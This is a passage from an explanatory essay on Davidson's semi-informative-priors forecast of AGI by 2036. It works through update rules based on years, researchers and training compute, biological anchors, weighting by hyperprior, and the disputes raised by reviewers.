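The ordinary growth rate is the less well-supported number. The notes in Open Philanthropy's edition acknowledge that growth in all American research is not the same as growth in a typical field, because large fields dominate the total. A few big fields growing at 1% and many small ones growing at 8% could together produce 4.3%. The past achievements used to set the 1/300 came mostly from young fields, which tend to grow quickly from a small base, as AI did. Doubling the ordinary rate to 8.6%, at the high end for individual fields, cuts the central forecast from 7.9% to 5.1%. The lower forecast seems about as defensible, and it removes most of the gain from counting researchers.

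A change in the growth rate matters less. If AI research had grown by 11% a year until 2020 and then by 16%, the forecast would be 9.7%, almost exactly the same as with steady growth of 16%. There would be fewer past failures, but also fewer new trials, because the accumulated total of research would take years to start growing at 16%.

The forecast also depends on where the count starts. Going from no research to one researcher-year would take infinitely many 1% rises, so Davidson assumes that the field was already growing steadily in 1956. At 11% growth, a field of ten researchers would already have accumulated about 90 researcher-years, which is a lot for a field that had only just been named. Starting from 10 researcher-years instead adds about 50 ordinary years of failure and lowers the forecast to 7.4%.

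### A very long tail

Percentage trials also put a lot of probability on AGI being extremely far off. Davidson considers a case where the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. After that, each 1% increase in total research takes longer than the last, so trials become rarer. The chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years is about 41%, compared with roughly 0.02% under the calendar-year rule.

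He presents this as good news for anyone who thought the calendar-year tail was too thin, but it could equally count against the assumption about ignorance. With a starting estimate of 1/300, a quarter of the probability lies beyond a total of about 2 × 10¹⁸ researcher-years. Eight billion people working on nothing else would need nearly 300 million years to do that much research. A forecaster who finds so much probability there excessive should move some of it to smaller amounts of effort, which would raise the forecast for 2036.

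### Record-breaking training runs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train an AI system. Davidson's third trial is a 1% rise in the largest training compute so far. It rests on the same growth model, with the record *C* in place of total research:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × (d*C*/d*t*) × *A*^φ.

He would have preferred to count all the computation that goes into AI research, but the record is easier to measure and project. Using the record means a year without a new one contains no trials, however many smaller systems people train.

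Counting computation instead of years assumes that more computation drives progress towards AGI. Epoch AI points out that the same assumption is central to Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which takes the inside view that this method is meant to avoid. Agreement between the two forecasts would therefore be weaker support than it looks.

Since equal percentage rises are equal steps on a logarithmic scale, we can count in orders of magnitude. With one virtual success, the chance of AGI within the next *k* orders, after *n* orders of failure, is

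*k* / (*M* + *n* + *k*),

where *M* is now the number of orders from the start of the count to even odds.

Davidson starts from the computation that $1 bought in 1956. By 2020, a dollar bought about 11 orders of magnitude more. The largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $4.6 million, so spending had grown by 6.7 orders of magnitude from the initial $1. Together, these increases mean that computation had grown by 17.7 orders of magnitude without producing AGI. The choice of $1 is arbitrary, but starting from $100 would add only about two percentage points to the forecast.

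For 2036 he expects the price of computation to fall by another two orders. He then considers two levels of spending on the largest run. The cautious one is $100 million, which makes 3.3 further orders in total. The aggressive one is $100 billion, which makes 6.3. He called the first cautious because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. (The report prints "$100 million" above the aggressive table as well, but those figures are for $100 billion.)

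### Trading research against computation

One way to set the starting estimate for compute is to convert the researcher-year estimate. The conversion uses a ratio, *X*, such that one doubling of total researcher-years is as likely to produce AGI as *X* doublings of the largest training compute.

Davidson bases *X* on an OpenAI study of algorithmic efficiency. Over seven years, better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, by a factor of 44, which is equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of compute. At 11% growth, total researcher-years doubled about once in that time, so *X* is about 5.5, and he uses 5 for his central case. The true ratio may be higher, since researchers also make advances this test doesn't measure, such as inventing new kinds of system.

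A high *X* may seem odd to anyone who has heard that computation drives AI progress. But compute can drive most of the progress even if each doubling does little, provided that the doublings come quickly enough. (The notes in Open Philanthropy's edition define *X* a second time, as a ratio of elasticities, and have that ratio upside down. The definition above is the one that fits the calculation.)

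At ordinary growth of 4.3%, total research doubles about every 16.5 years. With *X* at 5, five doublings of compute, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, are worth those 16.5 years. One order is then worth about 11 ordinary years, and the median wait of 299 years becomes 27.3 orders. The forecasts are

3.3 / (27.3 + 17.7 + 3.3) ≈ 6.8% for $100 million, and

6.3 / (27.3 + 17.7 + 6.3) ≈ 12% for $100 billion.

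Davidson's figures with less rounding average about 9.5%. His full results for 2036 depend heavily on *X*:

| Calendar-year starting estimate | $100 million: *X* = 1 | *X* = 5 | *X* = 10 | $100 billion: *X* = 1 | *X* = 5 | *X* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 26% | 23% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 15% | 11% | 8.7% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 13% | 7.0% | 4.4% | 22% | 13% | 8.1% |
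| 1/1000 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 15% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| 1/3000 | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0.58% | 8.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

The bottom row is the most surprising. Someone who began with a very sceptical 1/3000 a year would give AGI a 0.5% chance by 2036 if they counted years. They could end up at 8.1% if they expect spending to rise steeply and think a doubling of compute matters as much as a doubling of research (*X* = 1). However, the ImageNet study doesn't support a value of *X* that low.

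### A brain, a lifetime and evolution

The other way to set the starting estimate uses quantities from biology. Davidson's colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated that matching the human brain takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. From this estimate, and one of Cotra's for evolution, Davidson derives three reference points:

- Running a brain for two weeks, about 10⁶ seconds, takes 10²¹ FLOP. The first AGI will probably need at least as much computing power as a brain, and its developers will need at least two weeks of running time to find the faults. On this hypothesis, AGI has no chance of arriving below 10²¹ FLOP.
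- Running a brain for the first 30 years of life, about 10⁹ seconds, takes 10²⁴ FLOP. A person becomes generally intelligent in that time, so this hypothesis gives even odds of AGI by 10²⁴.
- The nervous systems of all the animals in our evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Evolution produced general intelligence with that much, so this hypothesis gives even odds by 10⁴¹.

He doesn't literally believe any of them. He uses them as anchors, in two separate calculations.

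The evolution calculation begins the count at 10²¹ and puts even odds 20 orders later, at 10⁴¹. GPT-3 had used about 300 times the two-week figure, so 2.5 orders had failed by 2020. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is

3.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 3.3) ≈ 13% for $100 million, and

6.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 6.3) ≈ 22% for $100 billion.

The lifetime calculation also starts at $1 in 1956 and assumes even odds of AGI by 10²⁴, 18.2 orders of magnitude later. AGI had not arrived in the first 17.7 of those orders. With rounded inputs, the formula gives 8.5% and 15%, slightly below Davidson's 8.9% and 16%.

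The evolution figure thus gives AGI a higher probability than the lifetime figure, although it requires 17 more orders of magnitude of computation. The difference comes from where the count starts. A forecaster using the lifetime figure would have given AGI almost even odds of arriving by 2020, and must lower the forecast sharply because it didn't. With the evolution figure, only 2.5 of the 20 orders of magnitude have been covered without success, so the forecast changes less.

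Combining the start at 10²¹ with even odds at 10²⁴ gives 38% for $100 million and 53% for $100 billion. Davidson rejects this combination because it puts half the probability within three orders of magnitude, which he considers far too confident for such speculative figures. He also thinks the two hypotheses conflict, because people who take the lifetime figure seriously usually allow that AGI might run on much less computation than a brain, and the two-week minimum rules that out.

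### When failure makes the next step more likely

So far, AGI has been assumed to be only 50% likely by the time we have used as much computation as evolution did. Some people would say it will very probably have arrived by then. The update rule can't represent this view well, because its long tail forces probability towards the start. Suppose AGI is impossible below 10²⁰ FLOP and 90% likely by 10⁴⁰. With one virtual success, AGI must then be 50% likely within about two orders of magnitude of 10²⁰ FLOP. Raising the 90% to 95% reduces this to about one order of magnitude.

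For a belief with an end-point, Davidson suggests a log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude in a range the same probability. He assigns 4% to each of the 20 orders between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹, 80% in total, and the other 20% to anything above. After failure over the first 2.5 orders, 90% of the probability remains, so the chance of AGI in each later order of the range is 0.04/0.90, or about 4.4%. The chance is about 15% over the next 3.3 orders and 28% over the next 6.3.

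The two priors respond to failure in opposite ways:

| Orders of magnitude above 10²¹ that have failed | Chance that the next order succeeds, evolution with the update rule | The same chance, log-uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 2.5 | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| 19 | 2.5% | 17% |

Under the update rule, the failure to build AGI so far is evidence that AGI is hard, whereas under the log-uniform prior it rules out the amounts of computation already tried. Most of the probability is then spread over larger amounts. Similarly, if a key is very probably in one of a desk's drawers, finding some of them empty makes each of the others more likely to hold it.

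Years of failure can reasonably make success look ever closer here, although that was an objection to the normal distribution. This holds only for someone with a good reason to believe in the end-point. The evolution figure is a rather shaky reason, because repeating evolution's computation would help only if developers also knew what to select for and could supply a suitable environment.

Davidson gives the four approaches equal weight:

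| How the forecaster sets the odds | Start of the count | Even odds, in orders after the start | 2036, with $100 million | 2036, with $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X* = 5, from 1/300 a year | $1 in 1956 | 27 | 7.0% | 13% |
| Human lifetime | $1 in 1956 | 18 | 8.9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 10²¹ FLOP | 20 | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform | 10²¹ FLOP | 12.5 | 15% | 29% |
| Average | | | 11% | 20% |

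Giving the two levels of spending equal weight as well produces his central estimate of 15%. His range is 2% to 25%.

### The failures that a late start removes

Half of the weight behind the 15% comes from two of Davidson's four approaches, which start counting at 10²¹ FLOP. At the pace of spending he describes, the largest runs would have covered the 2.5 orders of magnitude from there to GPT-3 in about five years, so these two approaches leave out nearly sixty of the 64 years of failure. If the evolution calculation still assumed even odds after 20 orders of magnitude but counted from 1956, it would give 8% and 14% instead of 13% and 22%.

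A late start raises the forecast more here than it did with calendar years, because with faster growth it removes more failures. With researcher-years, moving the start to 2000 raises the central forecast from 8% to 10%. The high-end forecast, which uses 1/100 and 16% growth, rises from 15% to 25%.

Whether this is fair depends on whether a program with less computation than a brain could have been AGI. If not, we learn nothing from the failures of the 1960s, just as we learn nothing from the absence of AGI in 1900. If cleverer methods might have succeeded on small computers, those failures count as evidence. The researchers of 1956 evidently thought such methods might succeed, since they expected significant advances with the machines they had.

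Davidson weighs the late start against another adjustment, halving the number of virtual successes. With researcher-years, this lowers the central forecast from 7.9% to 5.8% and the high one from 15% to 8.8%. With compute and no late start, it lowers the central forecast from 12% to 9.2%. He treats the two adjustments as roughly cancelling, and in one summary he reduces the compute figures to a central 13% and a high end of 22%, though he keeps 15% as the headline. They cancel only for someone who gives them about equal weight. For someone who accepts both, the late start has the larger effect, because it leaves hardly any failures to update on, so halving the virtual successes changes the forecast little.

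### Inputs that move together

Researchers and computation don't grow independently. Investors who see promising results pay for both, and larger budgets attract more people. The two rules also depend on the same number, because the *X* method converts the original 1/300 into a researcher-year estimate and then converts that into a compute estimate. If 1/300 is wrong, both of those estimates are wrong too. The fact that both new forecasts are above 4% is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

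Each rule also attributes all progress to one input. The ImageNet study treats research and computation as contributing to the same result, which suggests a better approach. Davidson mentions a trial that combines them but leaves it for future work. A rough version can be made by adding the two counts together. With *X* at 5, research counts as 164 ordinary years of past failure and computation as another 194. By 2036, research adds 41 more, and computation adds 37 with cautious spending or 69 with aggressive spending. The combined forecast is about 10.5% in the cautious case and 14% in the aggressive one, compared with 7% and 12% for computation alone. In the cautious case, counting both inputs more than doubles the number of future trials, but it also nearly doubles the number of past failures.

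Spending also depends on how difficult AGI is. Davidson notes that nobody would pay $100 billion for a training run unless earlier runs had brought good results, but the formula uses the same beliefs about difficulty at both levels of spending. If developers spend heavily mainly when AGI is within reach, the forecast is too low for the $100 billion case and too high for the $100 million case. The average of the two is probably a little low, because the extra trials would tend to happen when each is more likely to succeed.

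### Evidence the method had excluded

The recluse was not supposed to know how AI systems work or how much computation AGI would take. Both ways of setting the compute estimate break this restriction. The ImageNet result measures technical progress, and according to the notes in Open Philanthropy's edition, the method doesn't strictly allow it. The notes include a workaround, which is to imagine that someone gives the recluse this one result and the recluse uses it only to compare two inputs, not to estimate how far off AGI is.

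That defence works less well for the biological figures, which are direct guesses at the amount of computation AGI needs. Davidson admits they depart somewhat from the spirit of the exercise, but includes them because they lead to similar conclusions and so seem to make the result more robust. For each 1% rise in compute, they imply starting estimates about 1.5 times his central estimate from the *X* method.

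The lifetime and evolution figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and they give similar forecasts only because he pairs the larger one with a late start. If the count starts from what $1 bought in 1956, evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP is 35 orders of magnitude away, and the forecasts drop to about 6% and 11%. Pairing the lifetime figure with the late start gave 38% and 53%. The same three biological quantities can therefore give forecasts from about 6% to 53%, depending on which one marks the start, which one marks even odds and how much companies spend.

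## Combining the rules into one forecast

Counting years, researchers and computation gives central forecasts of about 4%, 8% and 15% for AGI by 2036. Davidson has no decisive reason to choose one, so he averages them. A first average, which weights the three rules equally and lowers the computation forecast to 13%, gives about 8%. But the rules also imply different probabilities that AGI would have been built before 2020, and an equal weighting doesn't account for how well each rule fits the failure to build it by then.

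### Weights that move with the evidence

Take two calendar-year rules that both count from 1956 with one virtual success. One has a starting estimate of 1/100 and the other 1/1000, and a forecaster in 1956 gives each a weight of 50%. Under a starting estimate of 1/*N*, the chance of 64 failures in a row is (*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1 + 64). That comes to

99/163 ≈ 61% for 1/100, and

999/1063 ≈ 94% for 1/1000.

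Bayes' theorem updates the two weights as it did heads and tails in the button example:

weight on 1/100 = (0.5 × 0.61) / (0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 0.94) ≈ 39%.

The other rule gets the remaining 61%. The forecast for 2036 is then 0.39 × 8.9% + 0.61 × 1.5% = 4.4%, whereas fixed weights would have given 5.2%. Davidson calls the weights a hyperprior, meaning a prior over update rules. Failure to build AGI now lowers the forecast both by lowering each rule's estimate and by moving weight towards the more pessimistic rules.

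The second effect is small unless some of the rules were very optimistic:

| Starting estimates with equal weight in 1956 | Weights at the end of 2020 | 2036, fixed weights | 2036, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 and 1/10,000 | 49%, 51% | 0.82% | 0.80% |
| 1/100 and 1/1000 | 39%, 61% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| 1/10 and 1/100 | 17%, 83% | 13% | 10% |
| 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 | 7.4%, 36%, 56% | 9.5% | 5.4% |

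According to the notes in Open Philanthropy's edition, the weights have to keep changing every year after 2020. That matters if you average the rules one year at a time, but averaging their forecasts for the whole period with the 2020 weights, as above, gives the same answer in one step.

The same procedure works for rules that count different things. Davidson pairs the calendar-year rule, at 1/300, with a series of alternatives that each start at 50%. The steepest compute rule, which treats a doubling of compute as equal to a doubling of research, drops to 23% by 2020, and the combined forecast falls from 13% to 8.3%. The evolution rule gains weight instead, because its count starts so late that it gave AGI little chance of arriving by 2020. (He prints 55% for its new weight, which would require it to have given AGI no chance at all. With 2.5 failed orders of magnitude out of 20, the figure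 should be about 52%.)

The initial weights must not already reflect the failure to build AGI, or the same evidence counts twice. Mixing rules also makes the forecast respond more strongly to failure than a single rule would. With half a virtual success, a century of failure lowers a single rule's estimate from 1/300 to 1/500. It lowers an equal mixture of 1/200 and 1/600, which also averages 1/300, to about 1/550. Raising the number of virtual successes slightly, from 0.5 to 0.65, cancels the difference.

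### Why fixed weights contradict themselves

Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional and that fixed weights might even be better. He changed his mind because of an example with another button. In it, a forecaster gives half the weight to the view that each press has a 50% chance of making a sound and half to the view that the button never makes a sound, and never changes those weights.

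The chance that the button ever makes a sound should be 50%, since a working button will sound sooner or later and a dead one never will. But with fixed weights, every press has a 25% chance of a sound, however many silences came before it. The chance of hearing something in the first three presses is then

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%.

A sound in the first three presses can't be more likely than a sound at any time. So the forecaster gives a sound at any time a 50% chance by one calculation and at least 58% by the other, and a bookmaker could offer them a set of bets on which they were certain to lose money. Updating after each silent press removes the contradiction. The chances for the three presses become 1/4, 1/6 and 1/10, which combine to 7/16, or about 44%. This is half the 7/8 chance that a working button would give.

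### If AGI is impossible

Every update rule so far implies that AGI will arrive eventually if effort keeps growing. Davidson adds a hypothesis under which no trial can succeed, to allow for the chance that nobody can ever build AGI. Under this hypothesis, failure up to 2020 was certain, so each further failure can only raise its weight.

Suppose that it starts with 20% and a calendar-year rule has the other 80%. For a starting estimate of 1/300, which gave 64 failures a probability of 82%, the new weight on impossibility is

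0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82) ≈ 23%.

A starting estimate of 1/10 gave 64 failures a probability of only 12%, and the weight on impossibility jumps to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12) ≈ 67%.

| Starting estimate | 2036, if AGI is certainly possible | Weight on impossibility by 2020, from 20% | 2036, with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 21% | 1.2% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 23% | 3.2% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 29% | 6.3% |
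| 1/50 | 12% | 37% | 7.9% |
| 1/20 | 16% | 52% | 7.7% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 67% | 5.9% |

The last column rises and then falls, so past a certain point more optimism in 1956 means less optimism in 2020. If AGI is possible, a higher starting estimate always raises the forecast, but only towards the ceiling of 20% that 64 failures impose. Meanwhile it makes those failures ever less likely unless AGI is impossible, and nothing limits that effect. Writing β for *N* − 1, the forecast in the last column is

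12.8β / ((β + 80)(β + 12.8)),

which peaks at 8.2% when the starting estimate is 1/33. No calendar-year rule of this kind can give more than that once a fifth of the initial weight is on impossibility. Laplace's starting estimate of 1/2 ends up with 94% on impossibility and a forecast of about 1.1%.

Davidson finds it implausible that a few decades of failure should nearly prove AGI impossible. He takes this as a strong reason to prefer starting estimates below 1/20 and a weak reason to prefer ones below 1/100. This is a fair test of whether someone really believes a starting estimate of 1/10, because anyone who did should have been astonished by 64 failures and would have to conclude that their view of the problem was badly wrong.

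For a moderate starting estimate, the effect of the extra hypothesis depends on where the estimate came from. If 25% was the overall chance of success within a century, allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible, then the rule that assumes AGI is possible needs a higher starting estimate, 1/221. The forecast is then 4.0%, almost the same as the 4.2% without the hypothesis. If 25% applied only to feasible projects, the forecast drops to 3.2%. The 1/300 estimate seems to fall between these two cases, because it came from a class of feasible technologies but included an allowance for missing failures, some of which presumably had unattainable goals.

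Davidson raises the weight on "impossible" a little to include the view that AGI has so many independent requirements that a century of work has almost no chance of meeting them all. For a forecast to 2036, it hardly matters whether AGI is impossible or many centuries away.

### The low, central and high cases

With these pieces, Davidson builds three complete forecasts:

| | Low | Central | High |
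|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Initial weight on rules with a late start, or on impossibility in the high case | 0% | 15% | 80% |
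| Yearly growth in researcher-years | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest training run by 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by the end of 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by the end of 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

In the central case, only the evolution rule has a late start. In the high case, the calendar-year and researcher-year rules also count from 2000. (An appendix lists 11% growth for the high case instead of 16%, which would give about 17% by 2036.)

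The central forecast is easy to take apart. The formulas from the earlier calculations, with his inputs, give:

| Hypothesis | Initial weight | Chance it gave to no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Its forecast for 2036 | Percentage points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8.0% | 2.1 |
| Compute, *X* = 5 | 5% | 61% | 4% | 8.8% | 0.4 |
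| Compute, human lifetime | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% | 0.7 |
| Compute, evolution | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% | 2.8 |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The total is 7.4%. Davidson gives 7.5% in one place and 7.3% in another, and rounds the headline figure up to 8%. Fixed weights would have given 7.6%, so the hyperprior changes the central forecast very little.

The evolution rule matters much more. It has 15% of the initial weight but supplies almost two fifths of the forecast, partly because it starts late. Dropping it and rescaling the other weights lowers the forecast to about 5.5%. The rule also relies on biological figures that the recluse wasn't supposed to have.

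The choice of rule makes less difference by 2100. The calendar-year rule alone, at 1/300, gives 18%, and the full mixture gives 20%. The mixture nearly doubles the forecast for 2036 because researchers and computation were growing fast in 2020. But for the years after 2036, Davidson assumes that research grows at the ordinary 4.3%, that spending on the largest run stays flat and that the price of computation halves only every two and a half years. The weight on impossibility also lowers the mixture's forecast for every year.

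### What separates 1% from 18%

Two choices account for most of the difference between the central and low cases. The low case gives compute no weight and doubles the weight on impossibility, and using those weights in the central case lowers its forecast from 7.4% to 4.1%. Changing the starting estimate to 1/1000 as well lowers it to 1.7%. The rest of the difference comes from slower growth and half a virtual success.

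The high case of 18% depends on several generous choices at once. Starting its calendar-year and researcher-year counts in 1956 would reduce it to about 14%. Keeping the late start but using 1/300 instead of 1/100 would give about 13%, and a largest training run of $1 billion instead of $100 billion would give about 16%. Someone who thinks AGI looked relatively easy in 1956 need not also expect fast growth in research or start counting late. Davidson therefore considers the low and high cases quite extreme, but still reasonable bounds.

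The starting estimates are based on reference classes, but Davidson says in his summary that he set the initial weights by intuition. He thought rules that rely on speculative steps deserve less weight, which counts against compute, while rules that use more of the recluse's information deserve more, which counts in its favour. He judged these considerations about equally strong and split the weight evenly, leaving 10% for impossibility. A forecaster more concerned about speculation could put 60% on calendar years and 30% on researcher-years and get about 4.5%. Davidson published an online tool with the report so that readers could try other weights.

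He adds that someone who thought in 2021 that the state of the technology ruled out AGI before the end of 2025 could count those five years as failures in advance. The central forecast would then fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Almost all of that drop comes from having 11 years left instead of 16, rather than from learning that AGI is hard. Under the calendar-year rule, the forecast falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, and it would still be 2.9% if the forecaster learned nothing from the five extra failures.

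### Can failure alone justify a low forecast?

Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 tends to rule out forecasts above 15% for 2036 but can't justify one much below 5%. In his own low case, for example, the rules gave no AGI by 2020 a probability of 90% or more, so the failure barely changed their forecasts.

The upper limit has a known exception, since a late start removes most of the failures. The lower limit needs more scrutiny. One way to test it is to let the starting estimate be as high as possible, so that the record of failure is the only source of doubt, and see how low the forecast can go. The answer depends on the number of virtual successes:

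| Virtual successes | Highest 2036 forecast that any starting estimate allows | 2036 forecast from 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8.9% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 6.4% |
| 0.25 | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The lesson holds comfortably in Davidson's preferred range of 0.5 to 1 virtual successes. Below about 0.23, it fails for everyone, no matter how optimistic they were in 1956. For example, with 0.1 virtual successes and a starting estimate of 1/100 a year, the chance of AGI in these 16 years would be 15% if the estimate never changed, but updating only on the failure so far lowers it to 2%. The lesson therefore depends on rejecting such low values, which express a belief that AGI is either quite easy or almost hopeless.

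A mixture of rules can express the same divided belief while every rule keeps one virtual success. The notes in Open Philanthropy's edition mention equal weights on 1/2 and 1/1000 as an extreme counterexample. In 1956, a forecaster with these weights would have given AGI a 48% chance of arriving within 16 years. By the end of 2020, over 98% of the weight would have been on the pessimistic 1/1000 rule, and the chance for the next 16 years would have been 1.8%.

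A less contrived case is someone who thought in 1956 that AGI had a 50% chance of being impossible, but that if it was possible it deserved a starting estimate of 1/50, the top of the range Davidson thinks defensible. That person's chance of AGI within 16 years would have been 12% at the outset and 3.7% after 64 failures. The final figure is low mainly because of the failures, and neither starting belief is absurd. The recluse knows that most experts think AGI feasible in principle, which counts against putting 50% on impossibility. But AGI, as defined here, also has to cost no more than a human, and that doesn't follow from its being feasible in principle.

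Even this sceptic's forecast is only a little below 5%. To get to 1% from the record of failure alone, a forecaster would need a much more sharply divided belief or a shorter period. The 5% covers 16 years, and even Laplace's rule gave only 1.5% for 2021 alone.

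## Disputes over the assumption of equal, independent trials

Under the calendar-year rule, AGI was most likely to arrive in 1957, with a chance of 1/300 in the central case, and the chance falls with each year without AGI. This is hard to believe, because in 1957 the field had only just been named.

The oddity comes from the assumption that every year has the same unknown chance of success, *p*, whatever happened in earlier years. A failed year can then be evidence that *p* is low, but it can't also bring AGI closer.

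### The objection from cumulative progress

A year of research that doesn't produce AGI usually still produces better methods, better machines and more trained people, so the next year may have a better chance of success. The update rule instead lowers the probability of success after every year of failure. It is also unclear what "first-trial probability" refers to if the earliest work had no chance of success.

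One critic made this point in an online discussion of the method, using the electric light bulb as an example. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing one. By the early nineteenth century, people were making expensive, short-lived electric lights, and later inventors improved on them as materials and the theory of electricity improved. On this view, the first attempts at an invention have essentially no chance of success, but the invention becomes almost inevitable once its prerequisites exist.

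Another participant replied that many models of innovation treat each paper or patent as a lottery ticket with similar odds, and that Edison found his filament by trying thousands of materials, with no better chance on the later ones. The critic answered that Edison's search was a short stretch at the end of a long history, since the first patent for an incandescent bulb came about 40 years before his. I think the critic is right. Equal odds suit a search through many candidates when everything else is in place, but not a 64-year period in which the amount of computation a dollar buys grew by 11 orders of magnitude.

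The critic called the framework "useless", accepting a series of trials as a reasonable simplification but rejecting the assumption that each trial has the same chance of success. The defence was that Davidson relaxes this assumption in an extension of his model, and that the forecast depends mostly on the starting estimate. The second claim can be checked by changing the assumption and recalculating the forecast.

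### What the academic reviewers disputed

Davidson published his report with three academic reviews and his replies to them. He refers readers to his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser for his longest discussion of whether AI research can be treated as a series of equal trials.

In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson objects to the presentation, contrasting papers that state their key assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them throughout, so that readers have to dig. The complaint has some force here, because the defence of equal trials is in the twelfth appendix and relies on an easily missed choice about what to hold fixed.

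The computer scientist Joseph Halpern called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He thought it gave too little attention to change over time. If AGI takes three breakthroughs, the forecaster has to recalculate after each one. A government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival that seemed close to AGI. Halpern suspected that ten clever people would think of many more such possibilities, and he wanted the model to allow for those nobody had thought of. Davidson accepted this and said his results should count as one perspective among several.

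Halpern mainly objected to expressing uncertainty as a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 1/2, although we know much more about the first. The update rule partly distinguishes them, because the fair coin would have a huge number of virtual successes and the other coin few, so a run of tails would move only the second estimate. But the difference is lost once the forecaster reports a single figure for 2036 and someone acts on it.

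Halpern would keep a set of weighted forecasts and choose the action that minimises weighted regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best available action. Davidson's reply compares this rule with maximising the average payoff, using five equally weighted forecasts, only one of which is that AGI is near. Investing in AI safety has a payoff of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing has a payoff of 1 either way. The average payoff from investing is 0.6, so someone maximising the average doesn't invest. The greatest possible regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so someone following Halpern's rule invests. This dispute is about how to act on a forecast, and it doesn't change the 8% estimate.

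### Getting the same forecast without equal trials

Davidson concedes that a more realistic model would have AGI arrive through many stages that build on each other, which would lower the chance of AGI in the earliest years. He gives three responses.

One way to allow for unequal trials is to start the count later. Starting in 1966, with the same estimate of 1/300, removes ten failures and raises the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 4.3%. He admits that this is crude, since the chance would have risen gradually instead of jumping from zero in 1966. Another way is to model the stages explicitly.

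The last and most fundamental response is that a forecaster can use an update rule without assuming that there are trials. The rule implies a probability, as seen from 1956, for each year in which AGI might first arrive, and the forecaster can adopt those probabilities directly. Suppose the critic is right that AGI is impossible until the year the last prerequisite is met, and certain from then on. A forecaster who doesn't know the year has to spread their belief over the possible ones. If they spread it as the update rule does, they will make the same forecasts as the rule after every failure, even though no year ever had a physical 1/300 chance of producing AGI.

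So the critic's account of invention can be true without making the forecast wrong, though it removes the main reason for preferring this particular probability distribution, as Davidson acknowledges. He argues that the choice hardly matters. When Halpern asked what it meant for a family of distributions to be "adequate", Davidson answered that using a different family, with its inputs chosen in a similar way, wouldn't change the result by more than a factor of two.

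The starting estimate is also defensible against the objection that a first trial is meaningless. Davidson chose 1/300 largely by asking how often comparable projects succeed within a century, and it corresponds to a 25% chance in the first hundred years. Someone who finds 1/300 absurd for 1957 can keep the 25% and spread it differently over the century.

### Several independent requirements

Davidson suggests that AGI may require several separate successes, because it has to do virtually every cognitive task. These might be in driving, teaching and consulting, or in vision, planning and social skills. Forecasting AGI may then be like estimating the chance that by 2036 people will have a unified theory of physics, a person on Mars and a building over a kilometre tall, where it would be natural to estimate the probability of each part and multiply.

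In his conjunctive model, AGI arrives when several independent requirements have all been met, in any order. Each requirement has its own update rule, counted in calendar years from 1956 with one virtual success. If each has β virtual failures, the chance that all *k* of them are met within *n* years is

(*n* / (β + *n*))^*k*.

After 64 years without AGI, the chance of it by the end of 2036 is therefore

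[(80/(β + 80))^*k* − (64/(β + 64))^*k*] / [1 − (64/(β + 64))^*k*].

Adding requirements while keeping β the same would simply make AGI harder. Davidson thinks his 1/300 already allows for AGI having many parts, because the past technologies behind it had many parts too. So he lowers β until the chance of AGI in the first hundred years matches that of the original rule. With two requirements, β drops from 299 to about 100, and the forecast rises from 4.2% to 5.4%. His forecasts for 2036 are below, with a column for each starting estimate that the original rule might have used:

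| Number of requirements | 1/50 | 1/300 | 1/1000 | 1/3000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Two | 14% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 15% | 6.9% | 2.9% | 0.7% |

(The formula gives 0.9% for the last entry, so the forecast rises down every column.)

The forecasts rise because the model assigns less probability to the early years. With two requirements, the chance of AGI in 1957 is about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 300. If the total probability for the century stays the same, the chance in later years must be higher. The yearly chance exceeds that of the original rule after about 33 years. With more requirements this takes longer, but according to the notes in Open Philanthropy's edition, it happens within 50 years even with a thousand requirements.

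This model also allows a failed year to be a year of progress. With β at 100 and two requirements, the chance of AGI in year *n*, given no AGI before, is approximately

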